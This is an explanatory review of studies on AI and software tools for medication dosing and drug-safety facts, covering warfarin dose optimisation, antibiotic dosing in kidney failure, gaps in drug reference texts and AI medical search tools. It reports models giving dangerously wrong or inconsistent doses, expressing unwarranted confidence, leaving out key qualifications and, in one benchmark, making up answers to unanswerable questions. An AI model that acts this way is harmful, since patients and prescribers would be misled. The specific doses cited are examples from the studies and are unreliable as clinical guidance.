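The clearest example is the question "Can I adjust my own warfarin dose?" ChatGPT firmly said no. Gemini also advised against it, but explained that some patients, after training and under a doctor's supervision, test their INR at home and adjust the dose themselves. Erkan and colleagues cite strong evidence that such self-management reduces complications. ChatGPT's answer is therefore right for most patients but wrong for those with this training, while Gemini's could encourage an untrained patient to try it. The question didn't indicate which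 kind of patient was asking. The researchers caution that answers to questions like these cannot reflect a person's age, comorbidities, other medicines or history of bleeding, so the models' high scores don't rule out the mistake in the antibiotic vignette.

### LEON: proposing doses and scoring them

One response to this problem is to give the language model medical sources and then test its suggestions with separate software. Yao, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine*, built a system called LEON that does this in four steps:

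1. The language model receives a description of the patient, searches sources such as medical textbooks and databases, and writes a summary of the knowledge it considers relevant.
2. It proposes a batch of 32 possible treatments, which in the warfarin task are doses.
3. Software gives each one a score.
4. The model sees the scores, comments on what seems to have worked, and proposes another batch, up to a total of 2,048 proposals.

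The score is μ(f + λc), where f is the outcome a statistical model predicts for this patient on this treatment, and c measures how closely the treatment resembles those in past records. The weight λ increases when the proposals differ too much from past practice, because the predictions are least reliable for such treatments. The multiplier μ is larger when the language model repeatedly proposes the kinds of treatment that score well, and close to zero when it does not favor them.

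For the warfarin task, Yao and colleagues used the consortium's patient data and a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. The table gives the average error for 100 patients.

| Method | Error, mg a week |
|---|---|
| LEON | 1.36 |
| Bayesian optimisation, a standard search method with no language model | 1.36 |
| The dose each patient actually received | 2.68 |
| The average dose, given to everyone | 3.46 |

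LEON did far better than giving everyone the same dose, but the search method without a language model did just as well as LEON. The textbooks and the model's reasoning therefore added no measurable benefit for warfarin, although LEON performed best on the HIV and cancer treatment tasks in the same paper.

The errors are also much smaller than they would be in a clinic. The study scored doses with a mathematical function fitted to patient records, without new INR tests. By this function, the patients' actual doses were off by 2.68 mg a week. But the consortium's records contain doses on which patients were stable, so much of that error probably comes from the function. LEON's error of 1.36 mg therefore cannot be compared with the 10.7 mg average error that Sharabiani and colleagues found when they tested the consortium's clinical equation against real stable doses.

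General facts also have a lasting influence in LEON, because the model writes its summary before it proposes any dose and the summary remains in every later prompt. Yao and colleagues found that performance depended on the quality of the sources, and warn that false or outdated information could carry through to the final treatment. A true statement that does not apply to the patient, such as a usual starting dose, could presumably do the same. The scores offer some protection because they show when a dose does badly, but only if the statistical model that produces them includes the relevant fact about the patient.

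Another of the paper's tasks was predicting a patient's risk of a bad reaction to a drug. LEON had an error of 12.4, while giving every patient the same typical answer had an error of 1.41, because the outcomes in the data were so uneven.

### Learning from a patient's own INR results

Other systems learn from the patient's own INR results, so they don't need a list of every relevant illness. None of those described below is a language model.

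CURATE.AI, developed in Singapore, uses only the patient's own doses and INRs. Its simpler version starts with two days on which the patient had different doses, plots how much the INR changed after each, and draws a straight line through the two points. The line predicts the change for any other dose, and each new result updates it. Gan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐assisted warfarin dose optimisation with CURATE.AI for clinical impact*, applied it to the 2018 hospital records of 127 patients. The straight-line version could make predictions for 118 of them. Of its 1,016 usable predictions, 62.3% were within 20% of the INR the laboratory then measured, and 68.0% were within 0.5 units.

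Two points are very few for a drug that takes days to act. In the simulated example that Gan and colleagues use to explain the method, the line slopes downwards, so a higher dose predicts a smaller rise in INR, the opposite of warfarin's real effect. A real patient's results could show the same pattern, for example if the doctor lowered the dose while the INR was still rising from earlier tablets.

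The researchers also estimated how often CURATE.AI would have kept patients in range, and found no significant difference from the doctors. Their method favored the software. When the predicted and measured INRs were both too high or both too low, they counted a success if the line contained any dose up to 14 mg that should have reached the target, even though nobody had tested that dose in the patient.

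In *AI-WAR*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a system of that name in current patients. It combines follow-up reminders for patients and doctors with dose suggestions from a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network that processes a series of measurements in order. The network's inputs include previous doses and INRs, age, height, weight, genotype, and whether the patient takes amiodarone or digoxin, a heart drug. The study included 400 patients at two hospitals in China, most of whom had had heart valve surgery. Patients chose whether to use the software or have ordinary care, so the researchers afterwards matched 118 patients from each group on characteristics such as age, sex, comorbidities and reason for treatment.

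The median time in therapeutic range was 81.3% with AI-WAR and 48.7% with ordinary care. The dose suggestions may account for only part of this difference. Patients who volunteer for regular remote follow-up may also take their tablets more carefully, and matching on age or diagnosis would not correct for that. Most of the improvement came from fewer low readings. About 47% of INRs in the ordinary-care group were below the target range, compared with 26% in the AI-WAR group. Reminders and prompt dose increases could achieve much of that without a neural network. The matched AI-WAR group had 18 adverse events and the ordinary-care group had 37, too few to show whether the software prevents serious bleeding.

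Li and colleagues then trained a newer network, which they tested only on the records of the 200 AI-WAR patients. It came within 20% of the prescribed dose 80.3% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the older network that the patients had used. Doctors had seen the older network's suggestions when they chose those doses, so the prescribed doses were not a fully independent standard. The newer network's accuracy rose from 67.5% at the first visit to 87.5% at the fifth, as it received more of each patient's history. Removing the genotype lowered its overall accuracy only to 78.7%, which fits the earlier evidence that INR results soon make up for missing genetic information.

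A patient's past results are a poor guide, however, when something has just changed. CURATE.AI's updates assume that the patient's condition and other treatment stay the same. If the 72-year-old with the bladder infection started co-trimoxazole, the old relationship between dose and INR would no longer hold, and the software would adjust only after later blood tests showed the change. AI-WAR has no input for antibiotics either. A language model could in principle warn the doctor before the first tablet because the new prescription is in the note, which makes the failure in that vignette more serious.

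### Few studies measured bleeding or clots

Better predictions of the INR or the dose are common in this field. For example, the review *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* (2026) describes a system that uses four days of a hospital patient's doses and INRs to predict the INR on the fifth. The system's accuracy at an outside hospital was 84.0%, compared with 81.9% for medical experts.

Evidence about harm is much scarcer. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* (Fülöp, Tóth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 studies with 122,411 patients. Only three reported bleeding, clots or deaths, and none was large enough to detect a difference in major bleeding. Eleven used existing records, and the longest follow-up was six months, although many patients take warfarin for life.

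The largest of the three studies, with 28,232 patients, found that an index of bad outcomes was 11% lower where doctors' doses agreed more often with an algorithm's. The confidence interval ran from a 19% reduction to no difference. Patients with stable INRs are easier for both doctors and algorithms to dose, so some of this association probably reflects differences between the patients.

The best accuracy figures also tended to come from the weaker studies. One study tested its model at a second site. At the site where the researchers developed the model, its average error was 1.0 mg a day, compared with 1.3 mg for doctors. At the second site, the average error was 1.8 mg a day for both.

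A convincing safety trial would need thousands of patients. Fülöp and colleagues estimate that detecting a fall in major bleeding from 2% to 1.5% would take about 3,500 patients in each group, but the standard formula gives about 10,800 per group for the usual 80% chance of detecting it. AI-WAR's matched groups had 118 patients each.

### Antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys

Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, tested language models on drugs that, unlike warfarin, have no routine blood test in most hospitals to reveal a wrong dose. They used three invented patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function:

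- a woman of 25 who had passed no urine for a day and needed the antibiotic cefepime;
- a boy of 11 on continuous dialysis, also needing cefepime;
- a girl of 2 with liver failure as well, on dialysis at a very high flow rate but still passing urine, who needed the antibiotic meropenem.

Six investigators put each case to the free versions of six systems between July and September 2025, although two investigators had an institutional subscription to Microsoft Copilot. The researchers compared the answers with doses they had agreed on beforehand from the literature and their own experience, and with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use. To measure consistency, one investigator put each case to the same system three times in fresh sessions. In the table, variation is the gap between the highest and lowest daily dose as a percentage of the lowest, so a change from 1 g to 3 g is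 200%.

| System | Agreement with experts' doses | Agreement with Lexicomp | Average variation between runs | Answers that admitted uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% | 50% | 50% |
| Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% | 126% | 6% |
| Claude | 69.3% | 27.7% | 108% | 100% |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 63.7% | 263% | 33% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 41.7% | 469% | 0% |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 5.7% | 248% | 33% |

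OpenEvidence, a tool built for clinicians around the medical literature, did best and cited real, relevant sources every time. The figures for Claude leave out cases where it declined to give a dose. In the most extreme case, one system's highest daily dose was eleven times its lowest for the same patient. A doctor who asked only once would not have seen this variation. ChatGPT's answers never expressed uncertainty about its ability to answer.

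Three cases are too few to estimate how often such errors occur, and Hambrick and colleagues expect that newer models could give quite different results. Experts also disagree about these doses, as the gap between the second and third columns suggests, but their disagreement cannot explain why one system gave several answers to the same question.

Dosing errors extend beyond warfarin, though not always for the same reason. In the antibiotic vignette, the model overlooked a fact that was incidental to the question. Here the question was about the kidney injury itself, and when they cited research, most systems cited studies of relevant patients. They had trouble using those facts to work out a dose.

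The first patient's creatinine, a waste product that doctors use to estimate kidney function, was 3.0 mg/dL. The Cockcroft–Gault formula, which many dosing tables rely on, converts this to a kidney function of about 27 mL/min. But the formula assumes a steady creatinine level, and hers was still rising. She was passing no urine, and her true kidney function was close to zero, so anyone who used the formula's result to look up her dose would give her too much.

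At least one answer looks like a reference fact applied to the wrong patient. Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who was passing no urine. That is the usual range for a serious infection in an adult with normal kidney function. Cefepime can damage the nervous system if it builds up.

Claude made a different kind of mistake with the 2-year-old, who weighed 10 kg. It correctly converted the dialysis flow to her body size and calculated how quickly her body would clear the meropenem. It then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day, well below the experts' range of 800 to 1,200 mg, without explaining how it reached that dose. It also converted its own recommendation to 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour, ten times the correct figure. Because the earlier equations were correct, a hurried reader could easily have trusted a dose too low to treat the infection.

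## A count of what drug reference texts leave out

In the bladder infection vignette, the model failed to use a fact that it had almost certainly learned. A model can also give unsafe advice because it never learned the relevant fact. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) argues that models fail on drug safety mainly because the articles and abstracts they learn from leave out many safety facts, not because they reason poorly about risk.

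### Comparing each drug with itself

Rayeed and colleagues compared each drug's indications with the same drug's contraindications. Famous drugs have long encyclopedia articles and thousands of research papers, so any given fact about them is more likely to appear in print. Comparing the indications of famous drugs with the contraindications of obscure ones would mostly measure how famous the drugs are.

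The researchers took the facts from PrimeKG, a knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as links between items, such as a drug and a disease). For each of 574 drugs, they drew three indications and three contraindications at random, 1,722 of each in total. Software searched for each disease's name in the drug's Wikipedia article, about 40 abstracts from PubMed (an index of medical research), and the drug's FDA labels, which they found for 472 of the drugs. A disease counted as named if the text contained its exact name or a common alternative. A broader family name, such as "diabetes" for type 1 diabetes, did not count.

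The main measure is the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, which pools the results across drugs. It is easy to calculate when every drug has three indications and three contraindications. Pairing each of a drug's indications with each of its contraindications gives nine pairs. The pooled odds ratio is the number of pairs, across all drugs, in which the text names only the indication, divided by the number in which it names only the contraindication. The table shows four invented drugs.

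| Drug | Indications named | Contraindications named | Indication-only pairs | Contraindication-only pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, famous | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0 × 2 = 0 |
| B, fairly well known | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| C, little known | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| D, obscure | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 × 3 = 0 | 3 × 0 = 0 |
| Total | | | 9 | 3 |

The pooled odds ratio is 9 ÷ 3 = 3, where 1 would mean equal coverage. Drug D doesn't affect the result because its text mentions none of the facts and so favors neither kind. Each pair compares facts about the same drug, so differences in how well known the drugs are cannot by themselves create a gap in coverage.

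### Coverage in Wikipedia, PubMed and FDA labels

| Text searched | Drugs | Indications named | Contraindications named | Pooled odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 574 | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 574 | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed | 574 | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |
| FDA label, one section only | 472 | 19.1% | 2.6% | 9.85 |
| Whole FDA label | 472 | 23.7% | 22.9% | 1.05 |
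| All three sources | 472 | 34.0% | 26.7% | 1.43 |

In the "one section only" row, the software looked for indications in the label's Indications section and for contraindications in its Contraindications section. The Contraindications section contained only about a ninth of the contraindications found in the whole label. Most of the others were in warnings, lists of side effects and advice for particular groups of patients. A retrieval system that searched only the Contraindications section would therefore miss most of the label's contraindications. Human readers checked 50 of the facts that the software had not found in that section and agreed that 45 were absent.

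Half of the PubMed abstracts came from a search for side effects and contraindications. That search raised the share of contraindications named only from 10.2% to 11.4%, so the gap in PubMed is not due to a search that overlooked harm.

PrimeKG lists about three times as many contraindications as indications, and a short article cannot include them all. After Rayeed and colleagues adjusted for this, Wikipedia and PubMed still named contraindications less often than indications. In Wikipedia, the gap was 13.9 percentage points for drugs with three to five facts of the relevant kind, but only 1.6 points, which could be chance, for drugs with 13 or more. About two thirds of the sampled contraindications belong to this second group.

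### What PrimeKG counts as a contraindication

Most of these contraindications are warnings rather than prohibitions. Four annotators read a sample of sentences that named a contraindicated disease. Only 10% to 11% of the sentences ruled the drug out. Another 82% to 83% warned that the drug could cause or worsen the disease, or called for caution. Some were entries in lists of side effects. For example, a label may list agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells, as a side effect without giving advice for patients who already have it.

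FDA labels appear balanced only when these warnings are counted. When Rayeed and colleagues counted only outright prohibitions, they found 18.9% of indications and 2.2% of contraindications in whole labels. Labels contain much more safety information than Wikipedia, but a prescriber often has to work out what it means for a particular patient.

Matching by name also makes coverage look worse than it is. The antibiotic ciprofloxacin has a prominent label warning that it can worsen myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens muscles. PrimeKG lists the contraindication as "adult-onset myasthenia gravis", so the software counted it as missing, although any clinician would apply the warning to such a patient. Even whole labels named under a quarter of the sampled contraindications, but nobody has measured how many of the rest are true omissions.

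### Accuracy from memory

The researchers next tested Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models from Alibaba, on 600 indications and 600 contraindications. Each model had to choose one of five diseases to complete a sentence about a drug, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights.

| Parameters | Indications correct | Contraindications correct |
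|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.5% | 22.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 45.7% | 25.3% |
| 3 billion | 45.3% | 24.2% |
| 7 billion | 50.8% | 23.8% |
| 14 billion | 49.8% | 27.2% |

Accuracy rose by 18.3 points on indications and 5.0 points on contraindications from the smallest model to the largest. Rayeed and colleagues think larger models improved so little on contraindications because there was little text about them to learn from. The largest model's results on indications support this explanation, since it got 84.2% right among those named in Wikipedia and 42.9% among the others.

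However, the same model got only 40.0% of contraindications right (16 of 40) when Wikipedia named them. The gap from 84.2% is too wide to blame on the small sample. If Wikipedia is a fair guide to the model's training text, missing text cannot explain the low score either. The researchers suggest that an article usually opens with a drug's uses and mentions a warning once, in a long list. The wording of the test may matter too. The model had to complete "must not be given to patients who have", but most of the correct answers were diseases for which a label only advises caution, so a model that had learned the label accurately could reasonably have chosen another option.

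The link to training data is only a correlation, because Alibaba has not released the text that Qwen2.5 learned from. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) counted how often the training text of several other models explained clinical abbreviations. The models did better on the more common ones, which makes the proposed mechanism more plausible. But size made a large difference in that study. On one set of abbreviations, accuracy rose from 54% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to 71% for a 65-billion-parameter one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 96%. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024 and even its 14-billion-parameter version is small, so its near-flat results on contraindications are weak evidence about today's leading models.

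### Passages that name the disease, its family or neither

If missing text is the problem, supplying it should fix it. Rayeed and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 856 harder questions, first without added text and then with a passage about the drug from Wikipedia and PubMed. Most of the wrong options were diseases closely related to the right one, and the models could also answer that they did not have enough information. The table shows how the passage changed accuracy, in percentage points.

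| What the passage named | Indications | Contraindications |
|---|---|---|
| The exact disease | +11.1 | +14.2 |
| Only its family | −8.2 | +0.3 |
| Neither | −11.3 | −8.9 |

The drop in the last row is mostly desirable, because the models declined to answer much more often when the passage didn't help.

The researchers conclude from the first row that models use written safety facts as well as they use written benefits, but this compares improvements from very different starting levels. With the answer in the passage, the models answered 88% of indication questions correctly and declined 5.8%. For contraindication questions, they answered only 46% correctly and declined 41.6%. The passage eliminated about half of the failures on indications and a fifth of those on contraindications.

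Missing text is therefore only part of the cause, but the rest may not be poor reasoning. The questions asked which patients must not receive the drug. If the passage said only that the drug might worsen a disease, declining to answer was defensible. The experiment cannot distinguish a model that misread a warning from one that read it more strictly than the answer key.

The middle row shows a true but general statement leading a model to a wrong answer. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) studied this effect in *CLADE* with the same questions. They made two versions of each of 130 passages that named the right disease, one with the disease's name replaced by its family's name and one with the whole sentence deleted. Models declined to answer 17.4 points less often with the family name than with the sentence deleted, and gave more wrong answers. In one case, a model correctly answered from memory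 that lovastatin treats familial hyperlipidaemia, an inherited form of high blood fats. Given a passage that used only the general term "hyperlipidaemia", it switched to a different disease in the same family.

Telling the models to decline when a passage named only a broad category had limited success. They declined 15.2 points more often on those passages, but also 9.1 points more often on passages that contained the exact answer. When given only the family name, a model with 14 billion parameters did no better than the one with 7 billion.

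### Sending safety questions to the label

Rayeed and colleagues propose using general prose to answer questions about what a drug treats, and the whole FDA label or a structured drug database to answer questions about who should avoid it. They tried this on 726 of the harder questions, replacing Wikipedia and PubMed with label passages for the 346 about contraindications.

On the 135 of 346 questions where the label named the disease, accuracy rose by 15.8 points, from 40.0% to 55.8%. On a question about sumatriptan, a migraine drug, all three models chose the wrong heart disease after reading the general passage and the right one after reading the label. On the other 211 questions, where the label did not name the disease, accuracy fell by 4.9 points. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points over all 346 questions and by 1.5 points over all 726, but both gains could be due to chance.

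The task would also be harder in a working system. The researchers gave the software each question's type and cut each passage from the text around the known answer. In practice, many questions don't fit a single type. A doctor who asks which antibiotic to give a patient on warfarin is asking about treatment, but the answer depends on a safety fact. A router that classed this as a benefit question would send it to the wrong source.

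Routing works better when the source has an entry for every question. Bang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications*, connected GPT-4o mini to a Korean government database of unsafe prescriptions. Accuracy rose from 49–57% to 94% on age contraindications, 87% on pregnancy contraindications and 89% on dangerous drug combinations. The answer key came from the same database, so this mainly tested whether the system could find the right entry. The questions were also simple, such as whether a pregnant woman can take a named tablet, and none involved comorbidities.

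### Answering from whole labels

A system that looks up a question in the drug's label still has to find the answer there. Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *FDARxBench*, worked with FDA reviewers to test this on 700 labels. A language model wrote the benchmark's 17,223 questions, and automatic filters screened them. Some questions require one section of the label, some require two, and 3,935 have no answer in the label. The study tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives their accuracy on the answerable questions.

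| What the model received | One section needed | Two sections needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question (average) | 22% | 34% |
| The whole label (average) | 53% | 40% |
| Only the relevant passages (range) | 78–82% | 65–82% |

The models did far better when they were given the right passages, and their accuracy on one-section questions was lower for longer labels. This is further evidence that missing text is only part of the problem, since a model may also fail to find or use a fact that is in the text.

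The benchmark itself is probably part of the reason for the low scores, though. The average label is under 8,000 tokens, which is short for a current model. When given the whole label, all ten models, from a small Llama model to Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 50% and 56% on one-section questions. Such similar scores from such different models suggest that something in the questions or the marking limited them all. Another language model marked the answers against short reference answers, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that it may have marked correct answers as wrong when they were fuller than the reference.

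On average, the models correctly declined 97% of the questions that could not be answered from the label. But they also declined 17% of the answerable questions that needed one section of the label and 28% of those that needed two. Claude Opus 4.6 was the least likely to decline an answerable one-section question and by far the most likely to make up an answer, which it did for 23% of the unanswerable questions.

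These questions are about labels, so they cannot detect when a model knows a rule but misapplies it to a patient. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) addresses that problem.

### When a knowledge graph helps

Giving a model the knowledge graph itself would avoid the gaps in prose, but it made no clear difference to accuracy in one test. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, connected four OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.2, to PrimeKG and tested them on questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In one version, software added facts from the graph related to the question. In the other, the model wrote its own database queries, 82% of which returned something. Neither version changed any model's accuracy by more than 3.4 points,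 which is within the margin of error.

They then built a graph of invented drugs and diseases, which could not have been in any model's training data. Without the graph, the models scored 21% to 23% on four-option questions, about chance. With it, they scored 99% to 100%. A third test mixed 24 textbook facts with 80 invented ones. The models already answered all the textbook questions correctly without the graph, so it added nothing on those. On the invented facts, it raised accuracy by 68 to 78 percentage points. A simple database lookup with no language model also answered every question in this test correctly.

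Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph helps only with facts a model has not learned and cannot infer. They add the second condition because drugs of the same class tend to have names with the same ending, so the models could often guess what a newly approved drug treats. The principle is convincing, but the tests cover only the extremes, where a model has learned all of the relevant facts or none of them. Both researchers also have a commercial interest, because they work for the company that makes the graph software.

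Their further claim, that models already know what is in PrimeKG, is hard to reconcile with the Qwen2.5 results, where accuracy on PrimeKG's contraindications was close to chance. The OpenAI models may know more than Qwen2.5. Exam questions also probably concentrate on well-known facts, while Rayeed and colleagues drew theirs at random and included many obscure ones. If so, PrimeKG could still help with rare contraindications even though it did not improve exam scores. Testing this would require asking a leading model the contraindication questions with and without the graph, which neither study did.

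Mandarapu and Kunkunuru recommend retrieval for recent or private information, such as a hospital's own data. A patient's test results and medication list also fit this description.

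## Medical search tools that cite sound sources and still mislead

Medical search tools retrieve published literature and cite it next to their claims. A cited source may still describe patients unlike the one in question, or may qualify the claim a paragraph later.

### How the wording of a search changes the answer

To test their argument that accurate answers can mislead, Wong and colleagues ran 178 searches that patients might make, using Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, and Perplexity, an AI search engine. The searches covered 13 diagnoses that the medical literature largely treats as controversial and 28 procedures, such as breast biopsy. They used GPT-4o to check whether each answer included certain context, and spot-checked its results.

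| Search | Context the answer should give | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a disputed diagnosis | That it is disputed | 100% | 100% |
| Symptoms of that diagnosis | That it is disputed | 56% | 69% |
| Complications of a procedure | Any figures on how often they occur | 4% | 5% |
| Complications of a procedure | Benefits of the procedure | 6% | 10% |

Both engines mentioned the controversy whenever the search was for the disease's name alone, so they could find it. A search for symptoms implies that the disease exists, and many answers to such searches listed symptoms without mentioning any dispute.

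The wording also affected which sources the engines cited. The researchers asked why each procedure was safe and why it was dangerous, then compared the pages cited in the two answers using Jaccard similarity. This is the number of pages cited in both answers divided by the number cited in either. It averaged 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. If every answer cited ten pages, the two answers would share about three on Google and five on Perplexity. Any two differently worded searches will return somewhat different pages, but even when both answers cited the same page, they used very different parts of it.

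Wong and colleagues designed the searches to expose these problems, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary searches mislead people. Both companies have almost certainly replaced the models since then.

### A search about double mastectomy

One of the paper's examples concerns surgery to remove both breasts:

1. Someone searches for "should i get double mastectomy" because of cancer. The search includes nothing about the person's genes.
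2. The search engine finds a source that covers both why patients choose the operation and how well it works.
3. The answer includes a cited line that many patients choose it for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer returning.
4. The answer leaves out the source's statement that the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with specific genetic mutations.

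The line about patients' reasons is true, and the source supports it. But without the rest of the source, a reader will probably conclude that the operation makes the cancer less likely to return. This is roughly right for a patient with one of the mutations and wrong for most others. The retrieved document included this qualification about the mutations.

An answer can also give a figure or ranking for the wrong group. A search for common failures of mesh hernia surgery returned a list of the most frequent kinds of failure. These failures are common among operations that fail, but the answer gave no figure for how many operations fail, so a patient could easily think failure is common.

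Wong and colleagues propose that systems should work out why someone is probably asking, what each source was written to convey, and how a reader is likely to act on the answer. They did not build or test such a system. They consider an ordinary list of links safer than the engines they studied. But patients already use generated answers, and many lack the time or background to read several technical pages.

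One objection is that people should get what they ask for. A patient who looks up complications may already know the benefits, and unrequested material makes an answer longer and gives the user less control. Wong and colleagues reply that people tend to search for confirmation of what they already believe, and that knowing more about health does not fully prevent this. The objection is even weaker for prescribing, where the most important point may be one the user did not ask about, such as the warfarin interaction in the bladder infection vignette.

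### Two errors in OpenEvidence

Clinicians know better than most patients what an answer might be missing, and they have their own search tools. The most widely known is OpenEvidence, which did best in Hambrick and colleagues' test of antibiotic doses. The company says almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it, according to UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026).

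Jessica Bergsbaken, Paije Wilson and three colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked OpenEvidence specific questions about drug treatment and published the results in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*. According to the UW School of Pharmacy, the tool made mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medicine, including a dangerously high dose, and answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarising research that did not apply.

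The high dose looks like an error of fact, which a pharmacist could catch by looking up the drug in a standard reference, without knowing anything about the patient. Giving a full dose to someone whose kidneys have failed would be a different kind of error, because that dose is right for some patients but not for the one in the question.

The miscarriage answer is closer to the problem that Wong and colleagues describe, because the research did not fit the question. Treatment after a miscarriage depends on details such as how far the pregnancy had progressed and whether any tissue remains, so good evidence about one group of patients can be wrong for another. To catch this error, a reader has to open the paper and check whether what it studied matches the question. In WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a group of Wisconsin health librarians notes that research on the tool has largely overlooked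 errors in how it summarises sources.

Individual errors cannot show how often a tool fails. The study was also available by June 2026, so it tested an earlier version of OpenEvidence than the one now in use. In September, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company's new Darwin model had answered every question in MedQA correctly. That score is strong evidence of medical knowledge, but only weak evidence that the model would notice when a study does not apply.

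Bergsbaken recommends using AI tools alongside other resources. According to UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence*, the company behind OpenEvidence similarly emphasises that it does not provide medical advice and that users should verify what the tool produces.

### Doximity's test of dosing answers

Doximity, a professional network for US doctors, sells Doximity Ask, an assistant that competes with OpenEvidence. The two companies sued each other, with claims of corporate espionage, and settled in October 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*).

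Later that month, Doximity released its own research on dosing, in which general-purpose AI models often got medication doses wrong, sometimes dangerously, and Doximity's new dose verification tool outperformed them (Hughes, 2026, *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*). The company has an obvious interest in this result. *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) describes clinical reliability as a major part of how Doximity competes and lists the launch of its DoseCheck product as an example.

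The finding about general models is believable, because Hambrick and colleagues independently found large errors in the antibiotic doses these models gave. The claim that Doximity's tool does better needs an outside test, because the choice of questions and answer key can decide which tool scores higher. A tool that looks up doses in a reference will do very well if the answer key comes from the same reference, as happened in the Korean test of drug contraindications.

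Doximity says its assistant, Doximity Ask, gets medication doses, clinical scores and citation details from a fixed set of validated tools rather than from the model's memory. This should prevent most invented doses, but the lookup must include the right facts about the patient. Copilot gave the usual adult dose range of cefepime for a patient who was passing no urine. A lookup that specified only the drug and the infection could have returned the same range, but with a genuine citation.

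### The evidence that retrieval helps

Retrieval improves answers on average. The clearest comparison is *Don't stop the heart*, which tested GPT-5-Chat on potassium dosing with and without the relevant guideline. Potassium treatment is risky because too much can stop the heart. With the guideline, average accuracy rose from 45% to 65%, total errors fell from 165 to 104, and the remaining errors were less severe.

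The researchers gave the model the right document instead of making it search, so this was a test of reading. About a third of its answers were still wrong. Most errors, with or without the guideline, concerned the dose and what else to do at the same time. The model expressed high confidence in every response, so a doctor could not have used its confidence to identify the errors.

Retrieval can also help professionals check prescriptions. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested this on 91 prescribing errors in 40 invented cases from 16 specialties. Pharmacists with a retrieval-based model were 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists alone at detecting errors that could cause serious harm. Overall, pharmacists with the model found 61% of the errors, and 57% of the problems they flagged were real. The study compared pharmacists with and without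 the whole system, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from retrieval rather than from having any second reader.

Specialised tools may also beat general ones on safety. A team led by Stanford and Harvard physicians created NOHARM, a benchmark of harmful medical advice. Doximity reports that clinical AI systems outperformed general-purpose models by a wide margin in the automated part of the benchmark. Doximity Ask came first on the benchmark's sample of real clinical questions. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, disputed Doximity's score in comments to Fortune (2026), objecting that the study had allowed a re-test and had not been peer reviewed.

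The other main argument for these tools is that readers can check their answers. A doctor can open the cited document, which may include a warning the answer left out, but has no source to open when a model answers from memory. Someone who had followed the citation in the mastectomy answer would have found the exception for genetic mutations.

### What a citation check can detect

The simplest check is whether the cited source exists, and OpenEvidence does very well on this. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations from 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts, but they did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims. The tool also returned an average of about 33 citations per prompt, far more than a doctor could read between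 patients.

A stricter check is to compare each sentence with its source. Suppose a search tool gives the sentence "Most patients start warfarin on 5 mg a day" and cites the Cleveland Clinic review that recommends this. The table shows how the checks apply to the two invented patients from the dosing example, the man of 52 and the woman of 78 before she took amiodarone.

| Check | What the checker compares | Man of 52 | Woman of 78 |
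|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Citation and library index | Yes | Yes |
| Does the source support the sentence? | Sentence and source | Yes | Yes |
| Is 5 mg close to the dose the patient probably needs? | Dose and patient context | Yes, 3% below the equation's prediction | No, 46% above it |

The first two checks give the same results for both patients because neither uses any information about the patient. Passing them is therefore no evidence that the dose suits the woman.

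A strict checker would catch some distortions. For example, the tool would overstate its source if it dropped the word "most" and wrote that patients start on 5 mg. But even if the tool keeps the word, the doctor learns only that there are exceptions and still has to work out whether this patient is one of them.

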